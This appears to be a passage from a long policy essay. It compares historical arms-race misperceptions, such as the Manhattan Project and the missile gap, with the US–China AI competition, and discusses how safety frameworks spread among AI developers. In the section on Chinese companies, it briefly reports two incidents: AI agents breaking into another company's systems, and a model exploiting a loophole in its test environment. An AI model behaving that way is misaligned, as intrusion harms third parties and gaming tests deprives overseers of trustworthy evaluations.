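He was right about what they knew. But that same month, Germany decided against a full programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the government needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Germans continued modest research on reactors. The belief in a race therefore became false just as the Americans moved from research to production.

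The Allies took more than two years to be sure of this. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept the conclusion as final while some reports remained unexplained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led a scientific mission into captured German sites, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves still seems to have had doubts until the Allies seized the German scientists and their materials the following spring.

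Groves had a point, since failing to find a programme doesn't prove there isn't one, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. But anyone who reasons this way can keep a project going long after it has lost its original purpose.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, on moral grounds. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, he heard in November 1944 that Germany was not working on a bomb and immediately asked to return to Britain. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, but let him go on condition that he told nobody his reasons. CERN Courier notes that few others at Los Alamos questioned whether they should continue, although Germany was close to defeat and they knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

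Fear of Germany clearly made the Americans go faster, though it wasn't the only cause. A 1941 British report also helped persuade them by showing that a bomb was feasible. Belfield guesses that without the scientists' fear, nuclear weapons might have arrived a decade later. He points out that Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan all considered the cost and decided against a large wartime programme. That comparison is better evidence of the fear's effect than his estimate of a decade, which nobody can check.

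Germany did not race in response to the Manhattan Project. The Americans kept the project secret, so German leaders heard no public talk of a race. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on how much Germany had learned about it. One German scientist, asked during the war whether the Americans could already have a bomb, thought it extremely unlikely.

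But the Soviet Union, which had no serious programme during the war, did respond. Its spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), co-written by Belfield, argues that the Soviets could not have done this so quickly without the American project. The feared German bomb never appeared, but acting on that fear helped to start a race with the Soviet Union. Groves apparently had the Soviets in mind already, since Rotblat remembered him saying in 1944 that the project's whole purpose was to subdue the Russians.

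### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A few weeks later, it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

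In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history declassified in 2011, Parkinson and Potter compare the forecasts that American intelligence agencies approved in early 1960 with the numbers analysts later worked out.

| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers later found | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
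| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Soviet boasting caused part of the error. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give an impression of strength. The analysts had also seen repeated tests of the first Soviet ICBM and wrongly assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely, when it was too cumbersome for that. By 1960 the agencies no longer thought that the Soviets had a crash programme, but their forecasts were still far too high.

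The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, tended to give the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate served each service's short-term interests. Air Force generals who challenged President Eisenhower's defence policy had support from influential senators, including Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy.

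The scare also influenced the very close 1960 presidential election, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans and won. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes how intelligence officials briefed him on Soviet missiles during the campaign, but Belfield thinks it is still unclear whether Kennedy believed in the gap.

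Ellsberg believed in the missile gap, the supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs. In his first summer at RAND he worked seventy-hour weeks, and he didn't join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In his memoir, he described learning in 1961 that the Soviets had "exactly four ICBMs" against about forty American ones. He had assumed they were bent on world conquest, but they had passed up their only chance to disarm the United States with missiles. He concluded that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working obsessively to counter an illusory threat.

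Belfield dates this discovery to an intelligence estimate of June 1961, but that document still gave a range of 50 to 100 launchers. The agencies cut the range to between 10 and 25 in September, after new satellite photographs (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The CIA history's figure of four came from later analysis, but the gap was imaginary by either count.

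However, the September estimate doesn't support Ellsberg's conclusion about Soviet aims. The agencies thought that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and press on with a better model. They also thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and estimated that the Soviets already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. American officials were therefore right that the Soviets were competing, even though they had misjudged who was ahead.

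Belfield thinks that fear of a missile gap led the United States to develop and stockpile ICBMs around five years earlier than it otherwise would have. That fear can't have started the American programme, which had attempted a test flight two months before the Soviet success. It probably made the programme larger and faster, but the Americans kept building after they learned that there was no gap. In December 1962 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told Kennedy that he would take the requirement for strategic forces "and double it and buy it", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). By the time of McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers and 656 more on submarines. Either the programme had become hard to stop, or its supporters had wanted a large force for other reasons.

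### How the Soviets reacted

According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, the Soviet Union had 858 ICBMs by 1968, compared with 1,054 for the United States. American policy probably contributed to this buildup. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States knew it was ahead. Soviet leaders realised that the Americans could now count and find their few missiles, and began to fear a first strike. After the Cuban missile crisis a year later, the Soviets were "determined not to be humiliated again", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*, and pushed ahead with their nuclear forces.

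If this account is right, American boasting about being ahead may have alarmed Moscow more than American fears of being behind did. Belfield also describes the largest nuclear test in history, which took place nine days after Gilpatric's speech, as part of the Soviet response. The timing of the test may have been a response, but the Soviets could not have designed and built a bomb of that size in nine days.

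Some of the Soviet build-up was already under way. In September 1961 the American agencies forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, based partly on the sites under construction. The actual number was 91, so the growth up to then can be explained without American provocation. Most of the increase came later, when the Soviets had several reasons to build more, including the large American force and the memory of the Cuban missile crisis.

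American strategists argued for years about whether each side's build-up caused the other's. McNamara said in 1967 that a build-up by either side necessarily triggered a reaction by the other, and called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected that the United States had overestimated Soviet missile numbers for only about three years, and then underestimated future deployments for much longer. Harold Brown, a later secretary of defence, complained that the Soviets built up whether America did or not. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) published the stronger claim that American programmes since the 1960s had been reactions to the programmes and aggression of America's opponents.

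The American build-up began to level off in 1965, while the Soviet one continued. This doesn't show that the Soviets were indifferent to what America did, because a country that is behind has a reason to keep building after the leader stops. The belief in a missile gap was probably self-fulfilling in part. It was false, but it helped to enlarge the American force, which gave the Soviets another reason to expand a programme that would have grown anyway. By the time the Soviets had hundreds of ICBMs, Americans had stopped believing in the original gap.

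### Restraint that did not bring restraint

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed the country's stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The Soviet Union then cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

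Belfield presents the Soviet biological weapons programme as another mistaken race, in which the Soviets thought that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention. On his account, the belief was false and made the Soviets go faster. The Americans did not restart their programme in response, so the belief never came true.

This case is a problem for anyone who expects one side's restraint to calm the other. The United States had stopped, announced it and signed a treaty, and the Soviet Union raced anyway. Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat on any AI treaty, could cite it as a precedent. Someone who favours treaties could answer that the convention had no inspections, so the Soviets could not reliably check that the Americans had stopped.

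That answer depends on Belfield being right about Soviet motives. He gives the case one paragraph, cites no historian for it, and says only that fear of American cheating was part of the reason. In a later comment he adds that a large military and industrial lobby supported the programme. Officials who wanted the weapons for their own sake, or whose careers depended on them, might have cheated even with inspectors in the country.

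According to a reader's comment under Belfield's essay, Japan began its biological weapons programme because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, which the Japanese took as a sign that Western countries had programmes of their own. The comment gives no source, but if the story is true, it is closer than any of Belfield's cases to the fear that safety advocates might start a race by warning about AI.

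### What Belfield asks of people with good motives

Belfield wrote for people who work on AI risk, and thought many of them would recognise the urgency Ellsberg described at RAND and the feeling of knowing more than the government did. He had heard people in AI safety give the same reason for not paying into a pension. He worried that they would decide an opponent had perhaps a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI first, and would then support a crash programme to get there before it. He thought this would most likely be an American project aimed at China. A congressional commission proposed such a project two years later.

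He first asks them to be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they support or join a sprint. They could look for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, track computing power and government spending, and use intelligence from spies. He also asks them to be suspicious of secrecy. The Manhattan Project's managers kept Rotblat from explaining why he had left, and the government classified the 1961 missile estimates. Ellsberg thought his access to secret reports had misled him by making him feel he knew what was really happening.

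Belfield also wants scientists to remember that governments can't build such things without them. One reader objected that Szilárd and his colleagues had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that scientists can refuse to promote a race and can leave a programme when its justification disappears. Rotblat's resignation had no visible effect on the bomb, although a hundred resignations might have had one.

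Another reader accused Belfield of hindsight, since in 1941 nobody could rule out a German bomb and losing that race would have been terrible. Belfield agreed that the scientists had arguably been right to start. But they could not have been highly confident that Germany was sprinting, so under his own rule they should have waited. The history better supports a different rule, that people who join a race under uncertainty should decide beforehand what evidence would make them stop, and keep looking for it.

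The cases also can't show how common such mistakes are. A third reader pointed out that Belfield focused on two overestimates, but American officials had also underestimated the Soviets, expecting them to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield accepted this and said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to claim that most races are illusions.

AI differs from these weapons because companies develop it and release it to the public, so anyone can test a Chinese model on the day it comes out. A mistake as large as the missile gap, when the forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, would be hard to sustain for years about products that customers use every day. But public releases don't show which models a company is holding back, as Anthropic did with its first Claude, or whether a government intends to build superintelligence. The Bulletin article also cites the AI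 expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to match it, much as Khrushchev did with missiles.

Learning the truth might also change less in AI. If Washington had known in 1942 that Germany was not building a bomb, it might have cancelled the Manhattan Project or made it much smaller, since the bomb had no other customers. AI companies would still have customers and competitors if they learned tomorrow that China had no interest in AGI. Their releases also show rivals what is possible, which the Soviets needed spies to find out. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to a secret government project to build AGI than to the competition between companies.

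## Whether China is racing and how it has reacted to American race talk

Anyone can read China's published AI plans and download most of its leading models, so outsiders know far more about Chinese AI than American analysts knew about Soviet missiles in 1959. Outsiders still disagree about China's goals, partly because "China" can mean the central government, which writes the plans, or the companies that build the models, and they don't always want the same things.

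### What the government wants

The State Council's 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition", in a translation by the Chinese technology policy specialist Paul Triolo and three colleagues. So the government did see itself as competing. But the plan's milestones mostly concerned the size of the AI industry and China's standing in research. Those goals are closer to Brad Smith's contest for markets than to a sprint for a decisive strategic advantage.

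Later policies put more weight on getting people and firms to use AI. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that the government pushed adoption harder through the AI+ Initiative after Chinese developers began to match Western models in 2024. It also tried to give large and small firms more computing power and data. A 2024 Communist Party resolution, which Xi Jinping helped to draft, treated technology mainly as a way to reach social and economic goals and to escape dependence on foreign suppliers.

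Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign that the Chinese state was investing heavily in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote "The Most Dangerous Fiction", so he is hardly neutral. But anyone can check his main evidence, and a state project as large as American commentators describe would need data centres that are hard to hide. However, the evidence is old. Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt in 2025 that AGI was near, and they may have changed their minds since.

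Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the market. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that the two countries have different goals. American companies are spending enormous sums to reach AGI, while Chinese companies are trying to get "good enough" AI to as many people as possible. He points out that more than 100 million people a day use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, that developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and that China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots.

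Graylin compares this to a stag hunt in which America chases the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares. In a stag hunt, a hunter who chases the stag alone gets nothing. This weakens the comparison, because people who favour racing fear that one country could build superintelligence by itself. Graylin answers that rivals would copy it within weeks or months. If he is right, building it alone isn't worthwhile, but the analogy adds nothing to that argument.

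Triolo is also sceptical about the contest. According to the subtitle of his 2025 Cairo Review article, which Rendall and colleagues cite, it will have "no winners, many losers". This is a judgement about where a race would lead, so someone could agree with it and still believe that China is already racing.

### What the companies want

The best argument that China is racing starts with its companies. The head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. American executives such as Sam Altman announce the same ambitions. It would be inconsistent to take one country's executives at their word and dismiss the other's as marketing, since companies in both countries want to recruit researchers and impress investors.

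The state could also use these companies' work for its own ends. Graylin says that Chinese laboratories compete with each other far more than they conspire against America, and that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. But he accepts that Beijing can direct companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. It has already pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

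Another reason for doubt is that China might approach AGI without announcing it as a goal. A Bloomberg column in Mint reports that Zilan Qian, the researcher who asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, thinks many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own capabilities. She attributes the underestimate partly to Chinese researchers using different terms for this work. An analyst who searches Chinese plans for "AGI" could miss it.

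Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Using AI to act before an enemy does is a race in an ordinary sense, although it doesn't require AGI.

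None of this shows that the Chinese government is speeding up, or accepting more risk, because it expects America to reach AGI first. Jacob Helberg's 2024 claim that "China is racing towards AGI" fairly describes what some Chinese companies say they want, but it still lacks evidence as a description of state policy. People who want a national AI project in America need the claim to be true of the Chinese state, because they argue that only a government can compete with another government.

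### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models differ by several months. Graylin wrote in the spring of 2026 that the gap had narrowed from 12–14 months to 2–3, even though America was tightening its chip controls. ChinaTalk's more cautious estimate was 6–7 months.

Part of the difference may come from people measuring different things. Graylin cites an April 2026 ranking from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in which four of the six most-used models were Chinese. He also writes that the models Chinese companies launched around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. Popularity and price are good evidence of who is winning customers but weaker evidence of who could first build a system that improves itself, since a customer may sensibly choose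 a cheap model that is somewhat worse.

All such comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released to the public. Anthropic disclosed Mythos without making it generally available, so a comparison of only the models on sale would have understated the gap.

China is further behind in chips. Graylin puts its chip industry one to two generations behind the best Western products. In September 2026 Huawei, the main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, admitted that it could not make enough to meet demand at home. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending the export controls, so he had an interest in saying this, but Huawei's admission also suggests that China is behind.

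A small gap between American and Chinese AI doesn't show that China is racing, because Chinese developers get some of their speed from following American work closely, as ChinaTalk's estimate implied. They would presumably keep learning from American models even if American politicians stopped using the word "race".

### The 2017 plan

Whether American talk has changed what China does is a separate matter from what China wants, and the dates help in some cases.

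The Obama White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, and China's plan followed nine months later. The plan stated that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for national competitiveness and security, so the Chinese government was evidently watching other governments. It had also seen a spectacular demonstration of AI in March 2016, when a program built by DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game that began in China.

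American race talk can't explain China's plan, because most of it came later. The 2016 reports were mainly about research, jobs and regulation, and Washington began to fear losing an AI race when the plan came out. If American writing helped to produce the plan, it was fairly calm writing about why AI mattered. This counts against critics' hope that better vocabulary would prevent a race, since a government can read a rival's sober research strategy and decide it needs its own.

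### The chip controls

The October 2022 controls had a much clearer effect. Huawei's large share of China's AI chip market, worth about $50 billion, "stems directly from U.S. export controls", according to *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Chinese companies that could no longer buy Nvidia's best products needed another supplier. Beijing had already wanted its own chip industry for years, but the controls gave Chinese firms a commercial reason to want one too. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

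The Chinese government then limited chip purchases more than the American controls did. Even after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Graylin writes, Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to buy them, and remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had sold none. In November 2026 Bessent still reported "a paucity of orders".

Beijing's willingness to slow down its own laboratories so that its chip industry would have customers is some of the best evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI. A government that expected the decisive moment within two years would take every good chip it could get. Someone who believes that China is racing could plausibly reply that it is preparing for a long contest, in which depending on an enemy's chips would be fatal. But American advocates of a crash programme describe a shorter contest, which would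 not leave time to build a chip industry.

Chinese officials respond quickly to new American export controls and say what they are responding to. On 16 November 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's commerce ministry said the next day that it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. A year earlier, America had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month after that China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both sides then shelved those measures as part of a truce.

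In these exchanges, American policy explains China's response better than American language does. China also retaliated through trade, and nobody has shown that an export rule led a Chinese laboratory to cut its safety testing.

Race talk may still matter in how each government interprets the results. Liu and Widder compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek, which had trained its R1 model on Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export controls. American officials took a good model trained on such chips as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua concluded instead that America was trying to strangle Chinese industry and had failed. Xinhua also celebrated R1 as having put China in the lead, so race talk about AI also comes from China.

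Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the results as proof of the race. Their evidence fits the cycle, but it consists of what people wrote after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, so it shows how officials defended their policies, which may differ from how they chose them. Internet users were less excited. Engineers who cheered DeepSeek on the Chinese site Zhihu also pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software, and people on Reddit mostly discussed Nvidia's share price.

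### "Fear-mongering"

The clearest Chinese response to words alone came in September 2026. Two days after Amodei published his call for slower development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, presented this as criticism of Amodei's rhetoric. It also covered remarks by Trump and Speaker Johnson about staying ahead of China.

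Critics of safety advocates can point to this episode because Amodei wanted governments to take a danger seriously and would eventually need China's cooperation, but he attached his warning to a plan for keeping China behind. Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. Chinese readers could find support in Amodei's text for the suspicion that it would.

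But it isn't clear that leaving out the passage about China would have helped. According to VTC News' *Huawei*, a Vietnamese report that draws on Reuters, Chinese researchers, state media and commentators suspected that slowing development of the most advanced models would help American companies keep their lead. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would also preserve that lead, so the country in second place has reason to distrust such a proposal even without race talk.

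The ministry's response was also only a statement. Guo himself said on 28 September that China was willing to keep exchanging views with the United States through their government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Amodei's essay may have lost him some trust in China, but it didn't stop the two governments from talking.

### Eric Xu's answer

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, went further than the foreign ministry. At his company's conference in Shanghai on 17 September, reporters asked him about the American calls to slow down. He said American developers had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, and that they might perceive risks Chinese developers could not. According to The Standard, he thought Chinese companies might have to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too.

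An American appeal for caution led Xu, a prominent Chinese executive, to recommend more speed. He argued that people cannot judge a danger they have never encountered, not that China had to be first, so this is not a clear case of race talk fulfilling itself. Anthropic defended its work on frontier models in much the same way in 2023. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise.

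The argument has the same weakness whether it is made in China or the United States. If the dangers are real, a second group of companies hurrying to experience them makes the world less safe, and Chinese companies could learn a good deal from what American companies publish about their accidents. Xu did qualify his argument, saying that developers had to balance progress against risk and at least make sure that AI did good rather than harm. ifeng's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) summarises the transcript of his remarks, which Huawei released on 5 October.

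Commercial interest explains Xu's remark at least as well as American race talk does. Huawei sells the equipment that Chinese developers would need to speed up. It already can't meet demand, so a faster industry wouldn't bring it many more sales right away, but it would strengthen the case for building more capacity. American export controls had put Huawei in that position, so they contributed too. There is no evidence that any Chinese developer sped up because of what Xu said.

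### Signs that China has not settled on a race

In the same month that its foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering, China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document for managing the risks of AI. According to the column in Mint, the framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. If China were set on racing whatever the risk, its government would presumably discourage such talk. It also published the framework in English, evidently for foreign readers.

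The framework is a weaker guide to Chinese intentions than a confidential order would be, because a government can publish worries about control to look responsible. But the government also has a selfish reason to mean it, since, as Catherine Thorbecke argues, the Communist Party is unlikely to want autonomous machines that could weaken its hold on power. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, also reports that officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Reuters reports that China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

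Chinese companies have started to behave differently too, from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent. Since then:

- Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including tests of extreme risks by outside evaluators.
- DeepSeek has paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
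- Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu has carried out security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3 in stages.

Moonshot's decision is the most informative because the company sacrificed some of its own model's capability. The reports and reviews required less sacrifice, and they may help these companies win foreign customers who worry about Chinese software. The good conduct has also lasted only a few weeks, after years of neglect. Still, these companies were taking more care while American leaders were talking about the race as much as ever. If race talk reliably made rivals cut corners, Chinese developers should have been taking less care.

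They may have been responding to the American accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Chinese developers had to consider whether their own agents might do the same. An American security firm cited in Mint said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation. Zhipu is trying to reach the frontier, so Tang, like Amodei, is competing while asking for restraint.

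### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments have also started to talk about AI. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States in September 2026. Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first only within the trade negotiations. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was to meet by November. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

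Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, while competing for supremacy (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier hotlines are not encouraging, since Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the spy-balloon crisis of 2023.

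The APEC summit on 18 and 19 November produced little in writing about AI. China's official account had one line on it, calling for China and America to communicate, prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions, but neither government put this in a written statement. Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He also told the other leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

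Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that further AI safety talks had probably become less likely because a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had exposed a fight inside Trump's cabinet. She said Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". But the two sides had already chosen 27 November for the next round, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

These talks suggest that neither government thinks of AI purely as a race, though they are weak evidence of trust. Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, yet he sent his treasury secretary to discuss testing methods with China. China kept talking after new chip controls that it had threatened to retaliate against. But because trade officials run the dialogue, a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily end it. In that case, American policy would have damaged cooperation more than any speech.

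### What each side cannot see

Neither China nor the United States can see the other's most important AI work. Outsiders can test a Chinese model once its developer releases it, but they can't see which models the developer has held back, how much testing it skipped, or what officials have privately told it to build. Some Chinese safety measures may make this worse. For example, Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed, which may be prudent but leaves Americans with one less system to examine.

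Chinese observers similarly have to guess at what American laboratories can do, though they hear a great deal about American intentions from essays and presidential posts. Xu noted that most Chinese models are open, so their progress is relatively transparent, whereas only the American companies know what they have. Americans know more about the capabilities of Chinese models than about the intentions of Chinese leaders.

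When evidence is missing, people tend to assume what they already fear. Americans who favour a crash programme treat the lack of evidence for a Chinese one as a reason to insure against the possibility. When American executives describe alarming models that nobody outside their companies has tested, Chinese commentators suspect a trick to hold China back. Xu, more generously, thought the Americans might really have seen something, and so recommended that China catch up.

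Gilad Abiri, who attacked the "Regulation Sacrifice", proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a discussion might narrow the gap. Shared requirements would help each side judge how careful the other's companies are. But they would not cover models that a company or an army uses internally and never releases, which is where a race to superintelligence would most likely take place.

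## Whether competing gave safety-minded companies influence over their rivals

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic's systems, which would make it easier for outsiders to judge models the company hasn't released. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. If he did so because Anthropic had gone first, then competing at the frontier had given a safety-minded company some influence over its main rival, as Anthropic's founders had hoped.

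Anthropic calls this kind of influence a race to the top. Amodei gave his fullest account of how it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other companies can copy safety research once Anthropic publishes it. Responsible practices attract good researchers, which gives competitors a reason to match them, and detailed public reports on risk help society supervise the whole industry. When people tell Amodei that they joined because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

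On this account, almost any improvement at another company could be counted as a success. A stricter version of the claim is that rivals adopt a safety practice because a competitor at the frontier did, and keep it even when it slows them down or loses them money or customers. That version fails if the rivals would have adopted the practice anyway, or if they drop it once it becomes a disadvantage. It is also much weaker if a university or a campaign group could have set the same example without building frontier models.

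Even a small influence might justify competing. By the earlier formula, a careful developer's entry makes the world safer only if *p* × (*o* − *c*) > *d*, where *p* is its chance of leading, *c* and *o* are the chances of disaster if it or a rival leads, and *d* is the risk added by hurry. Suppose its example also lowers the rival's chance of disaster by *i*. This helps whenever the rival leads, so the condition becomes

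*p* × (*o* − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *i* > *d*.

In the earlier table, the ordinary rival has a 20 percent chance of causing disaster and the newcomer has a 10 percent chance. Suppose the newcomer has a 25 percent chance of leading. If its entry adds three points of risk, its example has to lower the rival's risk only from 20 percent to about 19.3 for the overall risk to stay the same. If its entry adds six points, the rival's risk has to fall to about 15.3. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the formula explains why Anthropic's defenders care so much about influence, since a company that will probably not lead does most of its good, if it does any, by influencing its rivals.

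### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It made if-then commitments, such as introducing stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) lists their adoption of similar policies among the RSP's successes, and writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight.

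Governments were also asking developers for safety policies. In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs before its summit at Bletchley Park. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next one, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit, so that promise explains its timing better than Anthropic's example does. OpenAI published its framework five months before the Seoul promise, so Anthropic's influence is more plausible in its case, although the British government had already made its request.

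These explanations overlap, because governments needed some idea of what to require of companies. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. If so, Anthropic influenced its rivals partly by giving legislators something to copy. That influence comes through legal requirements and has little to do with market competition.

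A company also gives up little by publishing a framework until one of its models reaches a threshold. Better evidence of influence comes from classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, because they use computing power and sometimes refuse a legitimate question. In May 2025 Anthropic began using them to block material that could help someone make biological weapons, and it says some other companies have since introduced similar ones. But a developer that fears lawsuits, or the deaths a biological weapon could cause, has reason enough to use classifiers without Anthropic's example.

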